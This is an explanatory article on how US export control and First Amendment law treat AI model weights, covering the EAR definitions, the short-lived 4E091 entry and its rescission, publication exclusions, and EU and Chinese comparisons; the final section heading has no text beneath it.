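# Model weights as information or controlled item in export control and First Amendment law

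## Model weights, export controls and free speech: the background

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies the calculations that use those numbers, they make a working copy of the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers or post them for anyone to download, and two areas of US law affect that choice. Export control law lets the government require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad or shares them with foreign nationals in the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including the publication of technical knowledge.

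It is usually clear whether First Amendment or export control law prevails. Anyone may print a recipe, and the government may require a license to export a device. A weight file resembles both. People can copy, post and email it like a recipe, but it runs on a suitable computer like a device, without the recipient having to learn anything from it or build anything.

The two treatments can be called the information side and the artifact side. A thing falls on the information side when the law treats it as communication that people may publish, and on the artifact side when the law treats it as an item whose transfer officials may license because of what it does. These labels are descriptive and are not legal categories. Taken literally, they mislead, because the export rules control a lot of information and do not control printed books, which are physical objects. Officials and judges use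 narrower terms, such as "technology", "published" and "speech". Each term has its own test, and the same file can meet one test and fail another.

### From training to a weight file

Training takes code, data and computation. Engineers write a program that fixes the architecture and fills the weights with random numbers. For a language model the data is text, cut into short pieces. The program feeds in a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and the program compares those probabilities with the piece that did come next. The comparison yields a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave the true continuation a low probability. The program then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would push the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

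$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *w* is one weight, *L* is the loss, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training a large model repeats this step over trillions of pieces of text. Further rounds use the same kind of step on examples and ratings of good answers to train the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. No engineer chooses any of the weights individually. At the end, the program saves the weights to disk. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes.

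People cannot read weights the way they read code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning ModelWeights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone with a rudimentary knowledge of Python could follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could make nothing of the weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes the comparison to support a contested legal argument, but the practical observation is hard to dispute.

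A paper about a model describes how its developers built it, but a reader who wants the model itself still has to write the code, collect the data and pay for the computation. Someone who has the weight file needs only the hardware to run it. They can use the model without the developer seeing their prompts, and the developer cannot recall their copy or any others they make. They can also train the model further, which costs far less than training from scratch and can remove its refusals.

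### Six objects

Suppose a company trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The project produces at least six things that someone might want to publish or send abroad.

- A research paper, which explains the method and the results in prose, equations and graphs.
- A training script, the human-written program that produces the weights. Other engineers can study it, and with data and hardware they can also run it.
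- The weight file.
- Access to the hosted model. A customer sends prompts to the company's servers and gets answers back, but never holds the weights, and the company can cut the customer off at any moment.
- One answer from the model. It might be a poem, an explanation of a common programming mistake, or working code that breaks into a particular product.
- An evaluation report, which records what testers asked the model to do, how they scored it and how well it did. Such a report might give nothing but percentages, or it might reproduce the attacks that worked.

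A rule can apply to model weights without affecting hosted access, or the reverse, though people often conflate the two. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses the June 2026 government order that led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models. It points out that a control on weights alone would not cover ordinary users of a hosted model, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. The control would, however, cover the provider's own staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, because of how the law defines "export."

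### How export licensing works

Several departments share responsibility for export licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The State Department licenses weapons and military data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, and some military items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). AI models are commercial products with possible military uses, so the EAR matter most here. The ITAR come up mainly in disputes about encryption software in the 1990s and about files for 3D-printed guns.

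BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers nearly every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, except those that other agencies control exclusively. It also excludes some things, chiefly printed books, published information and software, and the results of research intended for publication. The remaining items are "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS has jurisdiction over them, though exporting them may not require a licence.

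To find out, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a description and a reason for control. The letter in the number shows the kind of item. For example, 5D002 covers encryption software and 5E002 covers encryption technology. Items without an entry are designated EAR99 and can mostly be exported without a licence. For the rest, BIS (2024) explains in guidance to industry that the need for a licence depends on the item, the destination, the use and the user. The same product may therefore need a licence for one country but not for another. BIS added the weights of some AI models to the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration halted enforcement of the rule that May, according to *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a client note from the law firm Willkie.

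A company that needs a licence applies to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application, and each has 30 days to make a recommendation, according to the Congressional Research Service. If they disagree, the case goes through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, and a dissenting department can then take it to the President. BIS must give reasons for a refusal, and the applicant can appeal. Exporting without a required licence can be a crime, and the 2018 statute behind the EAR allows up to 20 years in prison for each criminal violation.

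The list covers technology and software as well as goods. BIS defines "technology" as the information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for a few related activities such as repairing it. This information can take any form, including a drawing, a table or a conversation. The regulations treat software separately and distinguish source code, the program as people write it, from object code, the same program translated for a computer to execute.

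Those distinctions matter most for "deemed exports". Under the EAR, giving a foreign person in the United States controlled technology or source code counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Such a "release" can happen when a foreign colleague sees source code on a screen, or in an exchange of e-mails. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show a file to a colleague at the next desk, if sending it to that colleague's home country would require one. The deemed-export rule excludes object code. If a regulation controls weights, a company's foreign staff may need a licence to handle them, depending on whether weights count as technology, source code or something closer to object code.

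Adding an entry to the list usually requires a published regulation. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately. The letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how to apply for a licence, and the policy BIS will use to review applications. BIS treats ignoring a letter like breaking any other licence requirement. These letters once tended to name particular customers. In 2025, however, about a month after using a letter to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chips, BIS barred three suppliers of chip-design software by letter from selling to any Chinese company without a licence. The law firm Kirkland (2025) called this a novel use of the tool. A letter that broad has much the same effect as a general rule, but it binds only its recipient and BIS issues it without prior public comment.

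### How a First Amendment case runs

When someone challenges a restriction as a violation of free speech, the court first has to decide whether the government is restricting speech. Speech is a broad category. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, includes photographs and videos, the act of publishing information, and some conduct, such as burning a flag in protest. Conduct is more likely to qualify when the person means to convey a particular message and onlookers would probably understand it. If a law restricts conduct with no expressive element, a court may apply no First Amendment test, and the government has to show at most a rational basis for the law. The government may also usually punish a few kinds of speech, including fraud and defamation.

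If the case involves protected speech, the court looks at what the law is aimed at. A ban on anti-war songs in a city park regulates content, while a volume limit on all concerts there is content-neutral. Similarly, the government may object to a technical file's message (what a reader would learn from it) or its function (what a machine would do with it). The law's target largely determines how strong a justification the court will require from the government.

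| | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Usual occasion | The law targets a topic, message or viewpoint | The law is content-neutral, or regulates advertising, or regulates conduct that mixes speech with something else |
| Interest the government must show | Compelling | Important or substantial |
| How closely the law must fit | No less restrictive means would serve | Not substantially broader than necessary |

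The government rarely survives strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny is also demanding, but laws pass it more often. The Supreme Court has recognised national security as a compelling interest, so a government that restricts a dangerous technology will seldom lose because its stated interest is too weak. It is more likely to lose because it can't meet its burden of showing that the harm is real rather than conjectural, or because the law is badly tailored. The Congressional Research Service notes that bad tailoring is often why laws fail either level of scrutiny.

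The version of intermediate scrutiny that matters most for code and weights comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). In March 1966, David O'Brien burned a draft registration card in front of a crowd on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse to persuade others to oppose the Vietnam War. Congress had made it a crime the year before to knowingly destroy such a card. An appeals court held that the new law singled out protesters, but the Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the conviction. It rejected the view that "an apparently limitless variety of conduct" becomes speech whenever the person means to express an idea by it. Still, it was willing to assume that burning the card had a communicative element, and it considered whether the First Amendment would then protect the act.

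The Court set out a four-part test. The government must have constitutional power to make the rule, the rule must further an important or substantial interest, that interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the incidental limit on speech must be no greater than the interest requires. Later decisions have read the last part as not requiring the least restrictive rule possible. O'Brien had argued that the card was only a notice, useless once read. The Court replied that the card also proved that its holder had registered, helped draft boards and registrants communicate, and reminded registrants to report a change of address. Burning it defeated those purposes whatever onlookers thought of the war, and the law applied equally to a card burned in private.

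Most disputes under this test are about whether the government's interest is unrelated to expression. A draft card carried information but also had a function in an administrative system, and the government could protect that function. If the government had punished O'Brien because burning the card might persuade people, the lenient test would not have applied.

The timing of a restriction on speech matters as well as its purpose. *First Amendment 101* (2026), from the civil liberties organisation ACLU, lists prior restraint among the burdens on speech. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it occurs, and courts presume it unconstitutional. When the government punishes a publication afterwards, the public has already seen it and a court has judged it. Under a licensing rule, one official can suppress a publication by refusing permission or failing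 to answer, and nobody else may ever learn what it contained.

An export licence has this form, since the sender must get permission first. The requirement is uncontroversial for goods such as lathes, but Rozenshtein recounts that it troubled a federal court in the 1990s, when the State Department applied it to the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's paper on encryption and the accompanying source code. The court held that the code, like the paper, was speech.

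## How export lists classify model weights

Export rules apply to particular kinds of item, and it is not obvious what kind of item a model weight file is. Classification was also the preliminary issue in Bernstein's dispute with the State Department. Officials had classed encryption software as a munition, and the question of whether his code was speech arose only because that classification required him to get a licence.

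The EAR sort everything they cover into commodities, software and technology. An item's category matters apart from how strictly the item is controlled, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code.

### Commodity, software and technology

The regulations define software as a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a sequence of instructions for carrying out a process, in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The definition lists blueprints, formulae, tables and computer-aided design files among its forms. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology.

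These terms suit a milling machine well. The machine is a commodity, the program that moves its cutting head is software, and the drawings and tolerances needed to build another machine are technology. The three are unlikely to be confused, because the drawings cannot do the work of the machine or its program.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that since 1996 has agreed on common lists of arms and dual-use items. The arrangement has no legal force, so each member writes the lists into national law. The US uses the Wassenaar definition of software. The Wassenaar definition of technology is slightly narrower than the US one, covering "specific information" necessary for the development, production or use of a product.

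### A weight file under each definition

A weight file contains no instructions. When a model runs, a separate program, the inference engine, loads the weights and uses them as the numbers it multiplies by. One common file format, safetensors, stores only those numbers and a short header with their names and dimensions. The case for calling weights software is that they determine what a model does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that first put weights on the control list, describes AI models as software programs that perform mathematical operations on user input.

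On a strict reading, the engine that runs a model is the program and the weights are its data. Some tools for running models on laptops make that reading awkward by packing both into a single executable file. The combined file is plainly software, and the weights account for nearly all of its size.

Weights fit the definition of technology better in some respects, but they are hard to separate from the item the technology is supposed to be for. The definition does not require that a person be able to read the information, and it lists a table of numbers as one possible form. Weights are also necessary for using a model, since a model without trained weights produces meaningless output. But technology has to be information necessary for using or making an item, as drawings are for a milling machine, and the drawings are separate from the machine. If the item here is the model, the weights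 are most of the item. Someone who receives them can run the model at once but has learned little about how to train one.

Weights could count as the information necessary to produce another working copy of the model, even if they teach their owner nothing. The definition covers design files, and a design file sent straight to a milling machine also produces a part without teaching its owner anything. This argument works, but it stretches the word "production" to include copying a file.

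Commodities are the remaining category, but a download does not fit easily as an article or supply. Still, BIS has treated a file like a commodity before. In a note to 5D002, the list entry for encryption software, BIS says it controls such software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". For licensing purposes, it treats the software in the same way as the corresponding encryption hardware. This reasoning treats software as an artifact rather than as information, and BIS could have applied it to weights but took a different approach.

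### The entry for model weights, 4E091

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, BIS created a separate entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Software entries use a D instead, as BIS did in 2020 for certain programs that train neural networks to analyse aerial and satellite images.

The heading, quoted in a client note on JD Supra, covers the parameters of an AI model trained using $10^{26}$ or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any value learned during training, so the term included both weights and biases, which a model adds rather than multiplies by. The operation count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and curation of training data. Because BIS named parameters explicitly, exporters did not have to argue about whether weights are "information necessary" for a given purpose.

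The entry required a licence for every destination in the world. BIS would presume denial, except for the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, France, South Korea and Taiwan, for which it would presume approval. In the explanatory part of the rule, however, BIS applies a presumption of denial to every application in one passage and gives the listed countries the presumption of approval in another, an inconsistency that could have decided an application. It also gives the threshold once as "more than" $10^{26}$ operations and once as $10^{26}$ "or more", a difference that could hardly matter in practice.

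Many transfers to allies would not have needed a licence application. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* sets out the only licence exception available for weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which depended on where the recipient had its headquarters. A French company could have received controlled weights in France, or at a data centre in India, if the facility storing them met specified security standards. An Indian company's office in Paris could not have used the exception. Nobody could have used it to send weights to China or another country under a US arms embargo, whoever owned the facility.

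BIS also exempted deemed exports to people employed by companies with headquarters in the United States or a listed country. A US laboratory could therefore have let a foreign researcher work with its weights without a licence. The exemption confirms that BIS did not regard weights as object code, which would have needed no exemption. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights covers the provider's own foreign staff. This is true by default, but officials can exempt those staff, as BIS did here.

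### Weights from foreign data centres

Under the 2025 rule, BIS could still control the weights of a large model trained abroad. BIS's foreign direct product rules have long extended US law to some foreign goods made with US technology, and the 2025 rule added one for weights. Under the text in AGORA, foreign-made weights were subject to the EAR if they met the description in 4E091 and were produced by a "complete plant" or a major component of one. The plant or component itself had to be subject to the EAR and fall under one of nine entries covering advanced chips, servers and related equipment.

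A Brazilian company that trained a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in São Paulo, on servers full of Nvidia chips, would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in India, or even to another company in Brazil. The servers would have counted as the major component, the data centre as the plant and the weights as the product. Fine-tuning the model afterwards, or quantising it (storing each weight with fewer digits to shrink the file), would not have removed the licence requirement.

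In its rule on 4E091, BIS described a model as a software program, classified its weights as technology, and used manufacturing language to regulate foreign versions as the output of a factory. These differences don't make the rule incoherent, since an agency may control something without having a theory of what it is. But anyone who cites 4E091 as proof that the government regards weights as information, or as a product, is ignoring part of the text.

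BIS also warned US cloud companies about training controlled models on their servers for customers based outside the listed countries. It made this a new "red flag", one of the warning signs that exporters are supposed to look out for. Because the customer might well export the weights to its home country, the provider was supposed to ask about its plans. If an unlicensed export followed, the provider might have aided and abetted it.

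### Why BIS chose the weights

BIS controlled weights mostly because of what they do and how easily they spread. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or can be reverse-engineered. A hostile government that has both still cannot use the model without the weights, and it cannot train its own without thousands of advanced chips. BIS already restricted those chips, so it saw restricting weights as a necessary complement.

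Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping to make a chemical weapon. A thief can copy the weights and send them anywhere at once, and after one leak, others would be hard to prevent. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains the weights and so gains permanent access to everything the model can do.

BIS also wanted each new generation of models to spread in stages, so that people could study its risks and develop safeguards before copies were stored around the world. Customers abroad could still use the same models through apps and programming interfaces, which the rule did not newly restrict.

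All of these reasons for an entry in the technology group concern the file as an artifact, not what a person might learn by reading it. They resemble the note on encryption software much more than the usual case for controlling a blueprint.

### One model above the threshold and one below

A common approximation for the computation that training takes is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of pieces of text in the training run. Each piece of text costs about two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. Two hypothetical models of the same design, trained by a US company that keeps both closed, show where the line fell.

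| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 700 billion | 700 billion |
| Pieces of training text | 24 trillion | 23 trillion |
| Operations | $1.008 \times 10^{26}$ | $0.966 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Sending the weights to an Indian company | Licence needed, denial presumed | No licence needed under 4E091 |
| Sending them to a French company in France | No licence if storage is secure enough | No licence needed under 4E091 |

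Model B was trained on about 4% less text than Model A. Users would struggle to tell the two apart, and their files are the same size. Any threshold separates some nearly identical cases, as a speed limit does, so this example is not an objection by itself.

Suppose the company gives Model B another $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations of training to make it better at programming. Later training counts, so the total rises to $1.006 \times 10^{26}$ and the new version needs a licence. Whether it needs one is less clear if the company uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Writing the attempts can take more computation than adjusting the weights. That computation counts if the attempts are part of training, but arguably not if they are a way of collecting training data, and BIS's explanation of the rule does not settle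 which they are.

A checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved part-way through training, raises a similar problem. A checkpoint of Model A saved when training had used $0.99 \times 10^{26}$ operations would have been below the threshold but almost as good as the finished model.

Two notes to the entry could exempt a model from control. Note 1 excluded weights that the developer had published. It also excluded models built on published weights, as long as the additional training used no more than $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations or 25% of a benchmark figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. A company could therefore have taken an open model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, added $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ and kept the result private. 4E091 would not have covered the resulting model, even though its total of $1.05 \times 10^{26}$ operations is higher than Model A's.

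Note 2 excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If someone posted a model that would take $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to match, Model A would no longer be controlled from that day, even though its file had not changed. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

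The wording of Note 2 does not quite achieve its purpose, because it compares numbers of operations while the reasoning behind it compares capabilities. A developer with unusually efficient methods might have trained a model that was better than any public one with fewer operations than "the number needed" to match the best open model. BIS also did not specify whose methods set that number. The ambiguity might have been manageable in practice, since exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS, and the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could issue technical opinions.

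### Compute as a legal criterion

Counting operations has advantages for a regulator. A developer sets a compute budget before training starts, so it knows in advance whether it will need a licence. Nobody has to agree on a list of dangerous abilities or how to test for them. The measure also matches the chip controls, which limit how much computing power a buyer can assemble.

BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. The research it relied on shows that performance rises with compute "given a fixed model architecture". But developers look for architectures, data and training methods that get more out of each operation, and each success lowers the compute needed for a given ability.

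In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Had 4E091 been in force, it would not have required a licence to export the weights of those models.

This undercuts both of BIS's reasons for its threshold. BIS expected the models that sharply lowered the barriers to dangerous activities to be the ones trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. It also left smaller models uncontrolled because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models, which made control pointless. The second reason was fair for models below the threshold in January 2025, but it does not apply to a closed model at the frontier.

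A lower compute threshold would also have caught weak models trained with a lot of compute, and BIS would have had to keep lowering it as methods improved. Note 2 would have automatically exempted more closed models as open models got better, but nothing in the entry would have extended the control to a strong model trained with little compute.

Another weakness is that inspecting a file does not reveal how many operations were used to train it. A customs officer or a customer can count the weights, which gives *N* in the formula above, but cannot tell how many pieces of text went into training. According to Anthropic, public estimates of its models' training compute have typically been too high. Enforcement would have relied on developers' own records. That is workable for a large US laboratory, which keeps such records and would face criminal penalties for lying about them. It is much harder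 for a file that has passed through several hands, or for a small model trained on the answers of a much larger one.

Capability testing comes closer to measuring what BIS cared about than a compute threshold does. But the developer learns the result only after paying to train the model, and that result depends on how hard the testers try. A compute threshold could still serve as an easy first filter for deciding which models to test, but it has become a poor sole test of whether a finished weight file needs a licence.

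Compute makes more sense as a basis for controlling chips. In the same post, Anthropic called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a government that limits a rival's compute slows that rival down whatever methods the rival uses. US policy has since moved in that direction.

### Rescission

The entry took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the whole rule, with a formal notice and a replacement to follow. Diamond and Schwartz of the law firm Thompson Hine reported that BIS officials had instructions not to enforce the rule.

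The formal notice took eighteen months. In the meantime, 4E091 stayed on the Commerce Control List because an announcement does not amend a regulation. Exporters had only the department's word that it would not enforce the entry. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was a "rule". Agencies must submit rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them.

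The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the uncertainty by formally rescinding the regulations that implemented the 2025 rule. This interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also states that BIS never enforced those regulations. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule deletes 4E091. A few parts of the 2025 rule survive, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, but neither of these applies to weights.

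The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry written for model weights. A closed weight file presumably falls under EAR99 and so mostly needs no licence, unless its developer designed it for a purpose that puts it under another entry. Embargoes and the bans on particular recipients and military uses still apply, and BIS can still send a developer an is-informed letter, which does not depend on a list entry. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until January 2027.

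The replacement regulates hardware by requiring a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed, added up across the data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, points out that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.

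An Nvidia H100 chip scores a little under 16,000 on that measure, so the new threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, these would need about ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The control on renting chips to Chinese companies therefore starts far below the amount of computation at which BIS had once proposed to control weights. It covers running models as well as training them, but it doesn't restrict weights that already exist. A US company that wants to send a finished frontier model to a data centre in Brazil needs a licence for the chips, unless an exclusion applies, but ordinarily doesn't need one for the weights.

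### Definitions in the European Union

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation takes its control list from Wassenaar and several other international agreements. Its definition of software matches the US one, including the requirement of a sequence of instructions, so there is the same obstacle to classifying a bare weight file as software under EU law as under US law.

The European and US definitions of technology differ in ways that could matter for weights. The European text covers "specific information" necessary for the development, production or use of "goods". The word "goods" matters little, since other entries on the same list control technology for software. "Use" matters more, because the regulation defines it as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. If information has to serve all of those purposes, weights do not qualify, because they let someone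 operate a model but do not help anyone repair or overhaul it. A European regulator who wanted to treat weights as technology would then probably have to argue that they are necessary for *producing* copies. The EAR join the same activities with "or", so information that serves a single one is enough.

That argument has had little occasion to come up, because the European Commission did not include an entry for model weights when it updated the list in September 2025. Exporting an unlisted file can still require authorisation if the authorities inform the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This power works much like an is-informed letter. It covers goods, software and technology, so officials can use it without deciding which of these a weight file is.

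European law counts sending software or technology out of the EU electronically as an export, but it has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. The distinction between technology and object code therefore matters less to a laboratory in Paris that employs foreign researchers than to one in San Francisco.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China moved towards controlling weights just as the United States was taking its entry, 4E091, off the list. China's Announcement No. 48, of October 2026, sets three tests for restricted weights. A model can be restricted if it meets any one of them, whereas 4E091 used a single threshold.

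The Chinese announcement also covers checkpoints, source code and know-how. 4E091 covered only learned values, and would not have covered a checkpoint saved just before training crossed the threshold. Its broader scope makes that kind of gap less likely in the Chinese measure, but also puts human-written code and engineers' knowledge under the same controls as the weights. The comment period on the draft provisions closed on 15 November.

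## When publication takes an item out of export control

A file's classification on the control list matters only while the file is subject to the EAR, and a developer can usually remove it from the EAR by publishing it. A US company may need a licence to send controlled weights to one customer in India. If the company posts the same weights where anyone can download them, the EAR no longer apply, and the Indian customer can download a copy.

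### What counts as published

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Classified material never qualifies, however widely it circulates. Commodities don't qualify either, so publishing a weight file would not remove it from export control if BIS ever classed weights as commodities rather than technology or software.

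Paragraph (a) introduces its examples of publication with "such as", so other methods can count too. Clause (1) covers subscriptions that any individual can buy, clause (2) covers open libraries and other public collections, and clause (3) covers unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can attend. Clause (4) covers unlimited distribution in any form, including posting on public websites, so an ordinary open-weight release falls under it.

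Clause (5) protects work that is not yet public. Authors may send a manuscript, a computer-readable dataset, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as they intend the material to become public if accepted. Authors who send reviewers a weight file with their paper could rely on this clause only if they mean to release the weights too.

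Paragraphs (b) and (c) keep some published encryption software under export control, along with published files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun.

The condition about further dissemination is fairly new. Under an older wording, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, information was published when it became "generally accessible to the interested public". Books and electronic media had to be free or priced at no more than the cost of reproduction and distribution. BIS rewrote the section in 2016 and dropped the price cap. A developer can now charge any price for a published file, but it may lose the exclusion if it forbids buyers to share the file.

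### The act of publishing

Read literally, section 734.7 leaves a gap, because the upload that makes a file public also sends it abroad while it is still unpublished. A strict reader might conclude that the upload needs a licence.

BIS used to reject that reading explicitly. An older set of official questions and answers, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes a scientist who wants to send a paper to a foreign journal. The research is in an area where exports to every country except Canada need a licence. The scientist needs no licence, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The current section lacks that wording, but clause (5) has the same effect for manuscripts, and clause (4) would be of little use if posting a file required permission.

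The State Department's ITAR have a narrower exclusion. They exclude information in the "public domain", and one listed way for information to enter it is unlimited distribution "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency". The State Department has read the ITAR to require authorisation before anyone first releases military technical data. In June 2015 it proposed adding this requirement to the definition, describing it as existing law. Critics objected that it amounted to a licensing system for speech. The department left the requirement out of the definitions it adopted in 2016, but did not settle whether the existing text already imposes it.

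The difference rarely matters for AI models, but it would matter for one that a contractor had trained specifically to guide a missile. On the State Department's reading, posting that model's weights without approval would itself be a violation, whereas posting a general-purpose model's weights ends export control over them.

### Fundamental research

Researchers often share their work with colleagues from abroad long before they publish it. Section 734.8 therefore excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on the research for proprietary or national security reasons.

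The exclusion grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open American science. In 1982, authors withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. Later that year, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the leakage, and advised against broad controls on campus research.

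President Reagan largely adopted the panel's approach in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, officials who want to restrict federally funded fundamental research are supposed to classify it. If they do not, its results stay unrestricted unless a statute provides otherwise. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from industrial development and production, whose results companies normally keep to themselves.

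If a university group trains a model and plans to post the weights, a doctoral student from China can work with the unfinished weights without a deemed-export licence. The group loses that protection if it accepts a grant that lets the sponsor veto publication, but the grant may allow a short review to protect patents or the sponsor's confidential information.

If a company publishes a paper but keeps the weights, the exclusion covers only the paper, because that is all its researchers intend to publish. The exclusion also does not cover controlled material that researchers receive from someone else. For example, if a company lends its closed weights to a university for safety research, the university's intention to publish its findings does not take the weights out of the EAR.

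It is hard to say that developers intend to publish a model's weights while they are still testing the model and deciding whether to release it. A laboratory that commits to release from the start therefore has a better claim to the exclusion than one that waits for its safety test results. This gives laboratories an incentive to commit before seeing those results, which is at odds with the rule's security purpose.

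### Published encryption software

Publishing an item has not always removed it from export control. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption software from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, but the usual exemption for published software did not apply to it. The question-and-answer supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) includes a warning that it does not cover the encryption software transferred in 1996. A programmer who posted such software online could be exporting it, no matter how many people could download it.

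BIS later relaxed the rule in stages. *15 CFR 740.13* (2016) contains a licence exception for encryption source code that would otherwise count as publicly available. A licence exception gives less protection than an exclusion, because the code remains subject to the EAR and BIS can attach conditions. One condition required the publisher to email the code's web address to BIS and the National Security Agency.

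Under the present paragraph (b), published encryption software stays subject to the EAR unless it is object code whose source code is also public and meets the conditions of section 742.15(b). Since 2021, those conditions have required an email only for non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. Posting an ordinary encryption library therefore requires no filing today, but a compiled program whose source code is kept secret stays subject to the EAR.

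The publication exclusion is part of a regulation, so BIS could amend it to add a paragraph for weights, as it did for encryption. It could not simply copy the encryption rule, because weights have no direct counterpart to the source code that experts can inspect for object code. The nearest equivalent would be the training code and data, and most developers of open-weight models do not release the data.

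### Open weights in the 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left open models out of 4E091, its 2025 control-list entry for model weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also decided that "for now" the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. With open models, small research groups could study safety and develop defences against misuse, and small companies could build products that the large laboratories lacked the expertise to make. BIS's example was translation software. By contrast, a closed model's full capabilities were available only to its developer, companies that negotiated access, and anyone who stole the weights.

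Section 734.7 already excludes published technology, so Note 1's exemption for published weights arguably changed nothing. The note's allowance for private models built on published weights had an effect because those models are unpublished and section 734.7 does not exclude them.

Note 2 tied the control on closed models to the strength of the best open model, which did not have to be American. On 27 July 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of industry benchmarks. If the entry had still been in force, the posting would have lifted the US licence requirement from every closed American model trained with less computation than it takes to match K3.

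Some of those American models might have been far more dangerous than K3. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* reports that K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks. Because Note 2 used aggregate scores, a closed model with much better hacking skills could have been exempt from control because K3 scored well in other areas.

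### Ending control by posting the file

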